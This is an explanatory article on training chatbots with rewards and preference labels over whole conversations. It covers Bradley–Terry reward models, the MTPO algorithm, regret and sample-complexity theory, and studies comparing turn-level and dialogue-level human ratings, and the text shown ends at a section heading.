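# Rewards and Preference Data for Whole Conversations

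## How a reward is learned, and what changes when it covers a conversation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to continue a text by predicting what comes next. After this first training, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with a list of similar questions instead of answering. To make it an assistant, developers add further stages of training, called post-training. One of these stages, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgements of the model's replies.

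In the usual form of RLHF, a person judges one reply at a time. But people often use a chatbot for tasks that take several exchanges, such as producing a working program or a letter they can send, and nobody can tell how well the task went until the end. Rewards for whole conversations let developers train a model on the conversation's outcome, alongside or instead of the quality of each reply.

### From comparisons to a score

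Developers start from a model that already follows instructions. They collect preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same message and a label for the better one. They usually use comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to these pairs so that it can give any reply a numerical score. Finally, they train the first model, now called the policy, to write replies that score highly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early case, used about 10,000 examples to teach the model to follow instructions, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final training.

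*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference data in its early work on Claude. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any task that could be done in text. At each step, the worker read two possible replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons, and the first batch of helpfulness data contained 44,000.

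A label records only which reply won. To get from wins to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance that a rater prefers A is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. These predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a score of 4 has meaning only in comparison with another score.

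The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen reply 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen reply 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, and each pair pushes on the score gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected reply being better. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. The reward model is usually a language model with one small added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number.

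Bai and colleagues checked whether real raters behave as the formula assumes by comparing the score gaps of their reward models with how often raters preferred the higher-scoring reply. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve very closely. With models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data, raters preferred the higher-scoring reply slightly more often than predicted.

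In the last step the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets how much it costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgement. Bai and colleagues trusted the scores within the range they had checked, and found significant failures when training pushed towards much higher ones.

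RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. Developers also train models with automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is right. Lambert describes how DeepSeek finished training its R1 model with a stage that mixed such checks with reward models for general preferences.

### When the user answers back

Ordinary RLHF ends each episode after one reply. The next prompt comes from the dataset, whatever the policy wrote. A prompt may contain earlier messages, but they are fixed text. This leaves out a basic part of reinforcement learning, which is that each action changes the situation for the next one.

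In a real conversation, the user's next message depends on the assistant's last one. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, model this as a decision process. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the assistant's reply. The next state adds that reply and the user's response to the conversation. The policy doesn't control what the user writes, but its reply influences the user's response and everything that follows. In their example, a seller opens with too high a price, which looks bad as a single message but may be part of a good strategy.

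Conversely, a high reward at every turn (one user message and the reply to it) need not add up to a good result, as Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *COLLABLLM*, which presents a method for training assistants over several turns. An assistant helping with an article can write a good introduction when asked, and later a good list of conclusions, but the two may not fit together in the same article.

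A smaller case is easier to keep in mind. A user asks for a cover letter and does not name the job. The assistant can draft one at once. The letter will be fluent and complete, with general phrases about motivation where the job should be. Or the assistant can ask one question: which job is this for? A rater who compares these two replies, and nothing further, will probably prefer the draft, since the question contains no letter at all. Now let both conversations run on. The user who got the question answers that the job is night shifts at a children's hospital, and the assistant writes a letter about that. The user who got the draft has to notice what is missing and ask for a rewrite, or else sends a letter that would fit any job. Drafting at once earns the better immediate rating; asking leads to the better letter. (One could put numbers on this by playing each reply forward many times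 and averaging the results.)

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this kind of rating led the leading chatbots of the time to guess so often at what an ambiguous question meant. Annotators ranked candidates for the next reply after seeing only the earlier conversation, which could make a complete answer look better than a clarifying question even when the answer rested on a guess. The paper's experiments used simulated users, so they did not measure how human raters behave.

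Some human evidence comes from question answering. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) describes a test in which three annotators considered each of 100 ambiguous questions. They chose between answering a clarifying question to get the matching answer and getting the answers to all interpretations at once. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59% of cases and the full list in 33%, with no majority in the remaining 8%. So people often accepted the extra step when choosing between whole exchanges. The result is modest because the annotators compared two ways of handling the question, with no sign that they had tried either, and because the alternative was a list of every answer, which is more useful than a single wrong guess.

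Clarifying questions are not always useful. If the user pasted the job advert two messages earlier, asking which job it is wastes a turn. When Wu and colleagues prompted a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to be proactive, it sometimes asked for clarification that nobody needed. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues label the direct answer as better when it satisfies as many users as a question does. A flat bonus for asking would teach the model to ask unnecessary questions, so the reward has to depend on what the question led to.

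The same dependence limits the use of old transcripts. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates static evaluation, where the conversation is fixed in advance, from interactive tasks, where the model's reply changes what it receives next. It classes most benchmarks in the family of MT-Bench, an early test with 80 two-turn dialogues, as static. If the assistant in a transcript drafted the letter, and a new policy instead asks which job it is for, the transcript contains no answer. A person or a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) has to supply one.

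### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Reward methods called "multi-turn" can differ in what the rater sees, what the label applies to, and what the reward model scores, so it helps to consider each separately.

The rater may see only the conversation up to a given reply, or may also see what came after it. The rater may give a turn-level label, which is a judgement of one assistant reply given the conversation so far, or a conversation-level label, which is a judgement of the whole conversation or of which of two conversations is better. The reward model may score one reply, with the earlier messages as input, or the whole conversation at once.

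A project can combine these in ways that its title does not reveal. Bai and colleagues' workers held entire conversations, but each label compared two replies at one point, and the worker never saw how the conversation would have continued after the rejected reply. In the cover-letter case, such a worker picks the draft and never sees the letter that the question would have led to. Zhang and colleagues have the rater answer the clarifying question, read the assistant's next reply, and prefer whichever first reply led to the expected answer. The label still applies to the first reply, though it is based on what the assistant says two messages later. Lang and colleagues use only preferences between two complete conversations. They argue that a rater can hardly know whether a clarifying question was the right move without seeing how the user reacted and how the assistant used that reaction.

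In the Bradley–Terry formula, A and B can be whole conversations instead of single replies. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole conversations and keeps the same loss. Finding useful training pairs is harder. If two conversations differ only in the last reply, a model that scores whole conversations can learn from that pair only what makes a last reply better. The researchers note that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of such pairs and single-turn pairs, because comparing two long conversations takes raters much more time and effort. They therefore generate pairs without raters. A simulated user and assistant continue the same opening twice, and in one version a hidden change to the instructions makes the assistant's reply worse at every turn.

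| Study | What the rater sees | What the label applies to | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | The conversation so far and two possible replies | One reply | One reply, with the conversation so far as input |
| Zhang and colleagues | The first reply, the user's answer and the next reply | The first reply | The first reply, with the user's request as input |
| Lang and colleagues | Two complete conversations | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, by comparison with another |
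| Li and colleagues (*MUSIC*) | No rater; one version is worse by design | The whole conversation | The whole conversation |

Some recent systems do not belong in the lower rows, because they use the conversation only as context for judging a single reply. *SDiaReward* (2026) presents a reward model for spoken dialogue that takes the sound and transcript of the full conversation as input but scores only a candidate for the final turn. The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for another speech model, based on comparing the policy's reply with a reference reply under the same conversation history. As defined, neither score covers the rest of the conversation after the reply. In the cover-letter case, such a reward model could still favour the question, but only if its training labels had already taken the better letter into account.

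Turn-level labels still have practical advantages. Four comparisons from one conversation show which reply was better at each of four points. With a single judgement of the whole conversation, it is unclear which turns were responsible, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Collecting judgements over live conversations is also awkward. Lambert mentions an open question about whether the person who writes the messages should also label the replies, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them. If different people do the two jobs, the labelling has to keep up with a live conversation, which he considers hardly practical.

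### Where the reward for a conversation can come from

Feedback on whole conversations comes from four main sources. Raters can read finished conversations and score them, or choose the better of two. An LLM judge, a language model given instructions for scoring or comparing conversations, can do the same job far more cheaply. If the task has a checkable result, such as a solved problem or an agreed price, that result can serve as an outcome reward. The last source is users' behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up, closing the tab or asking the same question again.

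Developers can combine these. Wu and colleagues add a measure of task success, such as the similarity of the finished document to a reference text, to an LLM judge's rating of the interaction from 0 to 1. They then subtract a length penalty, which grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A short question about the task adds slightly to the penalty, but it can still raise the total reward if it spares the user a long rewrite. Whether it does depends partly on a constant in the penalty that the developers choose.

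A reward for a conversation can also be the sum of scores for its turns. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) describes a system that infers a user's preferences as the dialogue proceeds. Each turn is scored on how well the inferred preferences match the true ones, which the researchers know in advance, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. Summing makes sense there because every turn has a right answer to check against. If the scores were raters' immediate impressions instead, opening the cover-letter conversation with a question would score lower than opening with a draft, and the total would include that difference however good the final letter was.

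## What theory says about rewarding whole conversations

Reinforcement learning can value each reply by how the conversation ends, instead of adding up immediate impressions. Theory also gives estimates of how many conversations a learner needs when each one has a single label.

### The conversation as a decision process

Lang and colleagues model a conversation as a contextual Markov decision process. The state x is the conversation so far, and the action y is the assistant's reply. The context is the opening prompt, and the conversation then runs for H turns, where H is called the horizon. A transition function gives the probability of each possible response from the user. The finished conversation, z, contains everything both sides wrote.

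"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the reply, however the conversation reached that state. If the state is the full text, this holds by definition, since the text already records the whole history. (That convenience causes trouble later on.)

The only feedback is the rater's choice between two finished conversations, which must begin with the same prompt. Averaging over many choices gives P(π ≻ π′), the chance that the rater prefers a conversation held by policy π to one held by π′.

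Besides hiding the user's answer from the rater, turn-level labels can become wrong as the assistant changes. As Lang and colleagues also point out, a reply has no fixed value, because its value depends on who writes the later replies. Suppose that drafting the letter at once gives a usable result 50% of the time. An untrained assistant that first asks which job it is makes poor use of the answer and ends with a usable letter 40% of the time. After some training it uses the answer well, and the figure rises to 80%. The label "the draft was better" was correct when the rater gave it but is now wrong, although the two opening replies are the same.

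Turn-level labels also compare only replies to the same history, so they never compare a conversation that began with a draft to one that began with a question and developed differently.

### Scoring a reply by the finished conversation

To train a policy on finished conversations, Lang and colleagues still need a score for each reply. They use a version of the Q-function, which in ordinary reinforcement learning is the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. Theirs uses preferences instead:

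Q(x, y) = average of [ P(z ≻ π′) − α × (sum of KL(π‖μ) over this turn and all later turns) ]

Here x is the conversation so far and y is the reply being scored. The average is over all the ways the conversation could continue, with π writing the assistant's later replies. P(z ≻ π′) is the chance that the finished conversation z beats a conversation held by a rival policy π′. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model μ, and α sets its weight. If we ignore the penalty, a question has a Q of 0.65 if the conversations that follow it beat the rival's 65% of the time.

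Most of reinforcement learning compares alternatives that all start from the current state. Here, unusually, π continues from the current state x, while π′ holds its own conversation from the opening prompt. Lang and colleagues want a policy that people prefer to every other policy, including policies that would never have reached x.

For example, an assistant that has already sent a generic letter can either patch it or start again. Raters prefer the conversation with the fresh start to the patched one 60% of the time. But the patched conversation wins 55% of the time against the rival's complete conversations, while the one with the fresh start wins 45%. Comparing only the two options at this point would favor the fresh start, and the policy would lose more often overall. Lang and colleagues prove that choosing better replies in each state, as measured by their Q, improves the policy's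 overall win rate.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

The numbers in that example are possible only if preferences form a cycle, in which the fresh start beats the patch, the patch beats the rival, and the rival beats the fresh start. Suppose the same happens with three conversation styles, so that brief beats thorough 70% of the time, thorough beats chatty 70% of the time, and chatty beats brief 70% of the time. A reward model that gives each style a single score cannot represent this, because it would have to score brief above thorough, thorough above chatty, and chatty above brief. If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each kind, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Small sampling differences then determine which style the policy learns, and another style beats that one 70% of the time.

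Lang and colleagues therefore drop the reward and look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π that maximises its lowest win rate P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′

The equilibrium policy uses each of the three styles a third of the time. Against an always-brief rival, it wins 50% of the time when it is brief, 30% when thorough and 70% when chatty, for an average of 50%. It also averages 50% against an always-thorough or always-chatty rival. Any other mixture wins less than half the time against at least one of these rivals. For example, a policy that is brief half the time and splits the rest equally between the other two styles wins only 45% of the time against an always-chatty rival.

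Cycles can appear even when every user's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank the styles brief, thorough, chatty; another third rank them thorough, chatty, brief; and the rest rank them chatty, brief, thorough. Two thirds of users then prefer brief to thorough, two thirds prefer thorough to chatty, and two thirds prefer chatty to brief. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) builds its impossibility result for reward models on such cycles. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, also reject the Bradley–Terry model, citing work from 1969 and 1970 on non-transitive preferences. That earlier work is about human choice in general, so it doesn't show how often cycles occur between whole conversations with a chatbot. When cycles come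 from differences between groups, an equal mixture of styles is a crude solution. It gives each user their least favourite style a third of the time, while an assistant that worked out which group a user belonged to could give everyone their favourite.

Lang and colleagues find the equilibrium with MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), an algorithm that trains the policy against itself. In each round, the current policy generates two conversations from the same prompt, and a preference model compares them. MTPO then raises the probability of replies with a high Q, while keeping the policy close to both its previous version and the starting model. With the drift penalty included, the equilibrium is unique, and the policy's distance from it is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds.

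The proof covers a "tabular" policy, which stores a separate probability for every reply in every state and uses exact Q values, neither of which a language model can do. The trained version estimates Q with a second network and omits the term that keeps each policy near the previous one, so the guarantee explains the design but does not cover the experiments.

### When scores for single turns are safe

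Wu, Viano and colleagues also describe a conversation as a game between two policies, but they assume a preference signal at every turn, comparing the two conversations so far. The policy maximises the sum of its win probabilities. They argue that feedback at each step helps a model learn which steps were wrong, and that a conversation with better early turns deserves more credit than an otherwise similar one.

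This can go wrong in the cover-letter case. If asking wins 20% of comparisons after the first turn and 80% after the second, its win rates sum to 1.0, as do those for drafting. Training would then favour neither, even though asking leads to the better letter four times out of five. More turns after the letter would help, since the advantage of asking would count again at each one. Wu, Viano and colleagues do prove faster convergence: their method needs a number of policy updates proportional to 1/ε to get within ε of equilibrium, compared with 1/ε² for earlier methods, including MTPO. But they attribute this to their optimisation algorithm, so it isn't evidence for labels at every turn.

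*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for when step rewards are harmless. A choice with a better outcome must lead to a higher total reward than a choice with a worse outcome. The reward for the step itself can be misleading, as long as the totals meet this condition. If the totals tie, training may settle on the worse choice.

One kind of turn score, a reply's advantage, meets this condition by construction. The advantage is the expected outcome after the reply minus the expected outcome before it, with a fixed reference policy writing the rest of the conversation. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that developers can safely use the advantage as the reply's reward. The more obvious choice, the expected outcome after the reply (the Q-function), can fail.

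Some invented figures make the difference visible. A reference assistant ends with a good letter 60% of the time after drafting at once and 30% after asking, because it handles the user's answer badly. It opens each way equally often, so its overall rate is 45%. A better assistant could reach 80% after drafting and 100% after asking. Now add up the scores over two turns:

| Opening | Sum of expected outcomes | Sum of advantages | Final success rate |
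|---|---|---|---|
| Draft at once | 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40 | 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 | 80% |
| Ask first | 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 | −0.15 + 0.70 = 0.55 | 100% |

Summing expected outcomes selects the draft because the reference assistant does poorly after a question, and that low estimate stays in the total. Summing advantages instead cancels the intermediate estimates, so each total equals the final success rate minus the original 45%. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which using the Q-function as a reward loses a third of the maximum possible reward. MTPO avoids this error because it uses Q only to choose between replies in the same state and never adds Q values across turns. The result supports scoring a turn by playing the conversation forward, as long as the score subtracts the right baseline.

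### Experiments with a teacher and a car dealer

Lang and colleagues tested their algorithms in two simulated settings. In the first, Education Dialogue, a teacher tries to teach a student a topic such as the periodic table. Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, wrote the original conversations, typically 10 to 15 turns long. Its prompts gave each student a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion, and each teacher a way of teaching, such as lecturing. The teacher did not know the student's preference in advance. The researchers then trained one small model on these conversations to play the teacher and another to play the student. They used versions of T5, an older family of language models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

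A large language model then compared pairs of conversations between the two, and its choices became the preference data. Its instructions described clear and enthusiastic teaching, active participation, and students who feel free to ask questions and disagree. They also included a direction to look at elements "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". So the label covered the whole conversation but measured the quality of the interaction more than what the student learned.

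The researchers compared conversation-level labels with two kinds of turn-level label. For "rated replies", the judge saw two possible replies and assessed their effect on the overall conversation. For "played forward", the researchers continued the conversation from each reply, and the judge compared the finished versions. They trained a policy on each kind of label with ordinary RLHF and with Nash-MD, a single-turn algorithm that searches for a Nash equilibrium. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO in which a blend of the current policy and the starting model plays both sides.

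The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, over 1,600 conversations per pairing and three training runs per method. Flan-T5 XL, a smaller model, judged the comparisons. The researchers had found that its judgments correlated with Gemini Ultra's. "Starting model" means the teacher before any reinforcement learning.

| Method | Against starting model | Against RLHF, rated replies | Against RLHF, played forward | Against multi-turn RLHF |
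|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, rated replies | 83.6 | – | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| RLHF, played forward | 80.3 | 48.5 | – | 40.8 |
| Nash-MD, rated replies | 65.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 32.8 |
| Nash-MD, played forward | 67.6 | 34.6 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | 60.1 | 59.2 | – |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 56.7 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 64.6 | 63.4 | 58.8 |

All three methods with conversation-level labels beat all four with turn-level labels. Letting the judge see how a conversation continued didn't help, since RLHF with conversations played forward did no better than RLHF with rated replies. Lang and colleagues give the explanation from the start of this section, that turn-level labels go out of date as the policy changes and compare only replies to a shared history. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

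MTPO also beat multi-turn RLHF, which the researchers expected because the preferences did not come from a reward. Each method beat all those ranked below it, from MTPO-τ at the top to the starting model at the bottom, so these results are not evidence of cycles. There could still be cycles between individual conversations, which averages like these would hide.

With Gemini Ultra as the judge and 1,000 conversations per pairing, the results depended heavily on the size of the policy. Multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF with rated replies in 54.8% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82.0% at 3 billion. MTPO-τ beat the same single-turn method in 72.3% of comparisons at the smaller size and about 95% at the larger. The two published figures for that pairing at the larger size, 95.1% and 6.9%, add up to 102%, so one of them must be slightly off. MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF in 71.2%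 of comparisons at the smaller size and 86.1% at the larger.

In the second setting, Car Dealer, the goal is to maximise the price at which a dealer sells a car to a simulated customer. Because this reward is a number, the researchers can test how much worse a learner does when its only feedback is which of two conversations went better. They turned the prices into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula and trained T5 models of 770 million parameters, with five runs per method.

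| Source of feedback | Method | Average reward (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prices | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.4 (±0.3) |
| Exact preferences | MTPO | 57.1 (±0.2) |
| Reward model learned from preferences | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 (±0.3) |
| Preference model learned from preferences | MTPO | 58.6 (±0.3) |

Training on preferences over whole conversations worked nearly as well as training on the prices themselves. Cycles in the preferences cannot explain MTPO's lead over RLHF in the last two rows, because the preferences were generated with the Bradley–Terry formula, which rules out cycles. The researchers suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model. If so, that may also explain part of MTPO's lead in Education Dialogue.

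The main comparisons used no human ratings. Models played the student, wrote the training conversations and chose the winners, and the researchers state that their goal was to match Gemini Ultra's preferences. The results are good evidence that an algorithm can learn from a model that compares whole conversations. They don't show that students would prefer these teachers or learn more from them, or that human raters would read two 15-turn conversations carefully enough, and agree often enough, to supply labels of the same quality. A model's attention doesn't vary from pair to pair, and it applies one set of written criteria, so its preferences are easier to learn than a crowd's.

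### The price of one label per conversation

A conversation-level label contains less information than a label for each turn. How much less depends on the setting, and theorists have studied several.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) assumes that an episode's label is the sum of hidden rewards for its individual steps, plus noise. Each episode then gives one equation. Suppose asking a question and then writing a short letter scores 5, asking and then writing a long one scores 3, and writing a short one without asking scores 4. Then writing a long one without asking should score 2, even if nobody has tried it. With enough overlapping episodes, ordinary least-squares regression recovers what the learner needs. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner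 can learn from a single "good" or "bad" label at the end of each episode, if the labels follow a formula whose form it knows.

These results bound regret, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with always using the best policy. For S possible states and A possible actions, Efroni and colleagues prove a bound proportional to SAH√K when the learner knows how the environment responds. The bound is S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K for an algorithm that is practical to run and must also learn the responses. In both cases, the average regret per episode falls towards zero as K grows.

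Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) show how regret depends on conversation length in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, which names dialogues with a language model as a motivating case. They let the rewards change adversarially from episode to episode but assume known responses. The best achievable regret is then proportional to H√(SAK) with feedback at every step and H²√(SAK) with one total per episode. Because average regret falls only with the square root of the number of episodes, the extra factor of H means that a ten-turn conversation needs about 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret as with feedback at every turn.

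Developers more often train on a fixed collection of labelled conversations. Evidence from mathematics had suggested that a single label was a serious handicap there. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on labels for each step of a solution picked out correct answers better than models trained on outcomes, at every size of dataset. Jia and colleagues argue that any such gap probably comes from the algorithms, and that outcome labels are not inherently much harder to learn from. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in an episode add up to its label, then trains on those rewards as if a rater had supplied them. To estimate a new policy's value to within ε, the number of labelled episodes they need is proportional to

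H³ × C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / ε²

where C, the coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one reach any given state and action. If C stays the same, doubling the length of an episode multiplies the requirement by eight.

It is surprising that this works, because errors on individual turns could cancel in the total. A reward model might overrate every first turn by 0.3, underrate every second turn by the same amount, and still get every total right. Only the totals matter, so such errors are harmless unless they cancel in the old conversations but not in the new ones. Jia and colleagues show that shared states limit this problem. If many openings lead to the same state and many endings follow from it, an error in one opening would have to cancel against every ending, or the predicted totals would not match the data.

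The same method works with preferences between episodes, but the error bound gains a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the highest possible total reward. Raising V from 1 to 3 multiplies that factor by about 164. This growth occurs because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters nearly always choose a conversation that is far better than the other, so their labels give little information about the size of the gap.

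Work from 2026 narrows the estimates. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for fixed datasets, which show that outcome labels add a single factor of H. For checking chains of reasoning with n steps, the thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that outcome labels require n/log n times as many examples as step labels, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

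Learning from one label per episode can be hard even when episodes are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data as they learn. Under a coverage condition, having only one label per episode again increases the data needed by about a factor of H, and preferences work as well as numerical outcomes. But the paper constructs a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d features, where a learner needs on the order of d² episodes if it sees the reward at each step and exponentially many in d if it sees only the total. It also shows that fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration can fail completely, because the policy may never collect the data that would correct the model.

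*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds a similarly discouraging worst case for language models, in which any algorithm that learns from outcome rewards may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model. As a rough illustration for conversations, suppose success requires the right reply at each of three turns, and the starting model produces it 1% of the time at each. Only one conversation in a million then succeeds, and all the others get the same label.

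### Whether human conversations fit the assumptions

Most of these guarantees assume that a conversation's quality is the sum of separate contributions from its turns. Human conversations often violate this assumption. For example, a clarifying question helps only if the next reply uses the answer. Giving every turn except the last a reward of zero satisfies the assumption formally, because the last turn's state contains the whole text, but the regression then learns nothing about which earlier turns helped. The approach of Chatterji and colleagues can allow for interactions between turns, but someone has to choose features of the conversation that capture them.

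The assumption about coverage is harder to defend. The argument of Jia and colleagues depends on different episodes passing through the same states, as happens in a board game. Two conversations almost never contain the same text, so if the text is the state, each state has only one history leading to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models, where the last state contains everything before it, coverage of single states amounts to coverage of whole episodes. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each reply in a particular ten-turn conversation. That conversation is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely under the new policy, and C is at least that large. The bound still holds, but it now grows exponentially with the number of turns, which the theorem was meant to avoid. The bounds of Efroni and colleagues and of Lancewicki and Mansour have a similar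 problem, since S would be the number of possible conversations.

Real reward models do better than this because they generalise between similar texts. The theory could account for this by using a shorter state. For a cover letter, it might be enough to record whether the assistant knows the job, whether a draft exists and what the user has complained about. Thousands of conversations would then share a state, and C could be small. Lang and colleagues allow states to be summaries of the conversation. But a summary has to preserve everything that affects the user's next message and the final label, including tone, trust and patience, and none of these theorems provides a way to find such a summary.

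Labels must also be right on average. Random disagreement between raters only raises the number of conversations needed. But a rater who forgets the first ten turns, or marks down every long conversation, produces an error that more data will not remove.

Even a perfectly accurate record of a conversation's outcome may provide little information about its individual turns. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model which predicts outcomes well must have learned something about the steps when the steps largely determine the outcome. This no longer follows when the steps only weakly determine the outcome. One false step usually ruins a mathematical proof, but a user can correct a misunderstanding in a conversation and still get a good letter, or leave after a flawless reply for an unrelated reason, such as catching a bus.

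Many practical algorithms work at the trajectory level. As *Drowning in Routine* (2026) explains, these methods apply one number to every turn of an episode, so a polite greeting gets the same push as the question that rescued the letter. The pushes on the greeting should average out over enough varied conversations, but until then they add noise. The alternatives are to learn how to divide the label among the turns, or to return to a given turn and try other replies from there. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) proves a lower bound on the samples needed by learners that must start every output from the beginning. Developers can return a simulated user to the third message as often as they like, but they can't do this with a real user, who remembers having answered it.

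## Experiments comparing ratings of turns with ratings of whole dialogues

Lang and colleagues used a language model to supply the labels, so their experiments don't show whether people are better at judging turns or whole conversations. Two studies from 2022 addressed that question by having people rate the same chatbots both ways. Those chatbots are long out of date, and they made small talk instead of helping with tasks. The results are still informative about raters, because people read, forget and get bored much as they did then.

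### Five protocols for comparing chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared five protocols in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. In chats with a human participant, a crowdworker played a character described in two sentences. The worker's side always opened with "Hi!", and the chat ended once each side had written six messages.

- Pairwise per-turn: after each message, the worker sees two possible replies, one from each model, and picks the better one. The conversation continues from the chosen reply.
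- Pairwise per-dialogue: a worker reads two finished conversations side by side, each between a person and one of the models, and picks the better speaker.
- Pairwise self-chat: the same, except that each model has been talking to itself.
- Single-model per-turn: the worker chats with one model and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
- Single-model per-dialogue: at the end of that same chat, the worker rates the model from 1 to 5.

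The first protocol is close to the way Bai and colleagues collected preference data for Claude. The second comes from *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), which argued that comparing single replies cannot reveal a chatbot that repeats itself, and that scores on a rating scale vary too much from rater to rater. The paper also tested different wordings of the question by having about 20 workers compare the same two conversations, one between two people and one between a person and a weak chatbot. When asked which speaker was more boring, 70% of workers gave the same answer, but agreement rose to 87% when they were told to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to name the more interesting one. With the best wordings, the average results ranked seven chatbots and a human baseline in a single order of engagingness, without the cycles that cause problems for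 reward models.

Smith and colleagues reused these wordings. They compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters from *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), with three variants that each differed from it in one way. In the length comparison, the variant had no minimum reply length, while the full model's replies had to be at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. In the size comparison, the variant had 90 million parameters. In the fine-tuning comparison, the variant was trained on Reddit posts but not trained further on dialogues.

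The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the full model won. For the per-turn columns, the researchers left out the opening turns and took a majority over the rest of each conversation. For the single-model columns, they drew random pairs of ratings, one for each model, and counted how often the full model's was higher.

| Comparison | Question | Pairwise, turn | Pairwise, dialogue | Pairwise, self-chat | Single, turn | Single, dialogue |
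|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Preference | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| Length | Humanness | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
| Length | Interestingness | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| Size | Preference | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| Size | Humanness | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| Size | Interestingness | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| Fine-tuning | Preference | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning | Humanness | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
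| Fine-tuning | Interestingness | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

Smith and colleagues expected the full model to be better in every case, so they took a higher percentage as a sign of a more sensitive protocol. Their expectation is reasonable for fine-tuning but less obviously so for length.

### Why the best protocol changed

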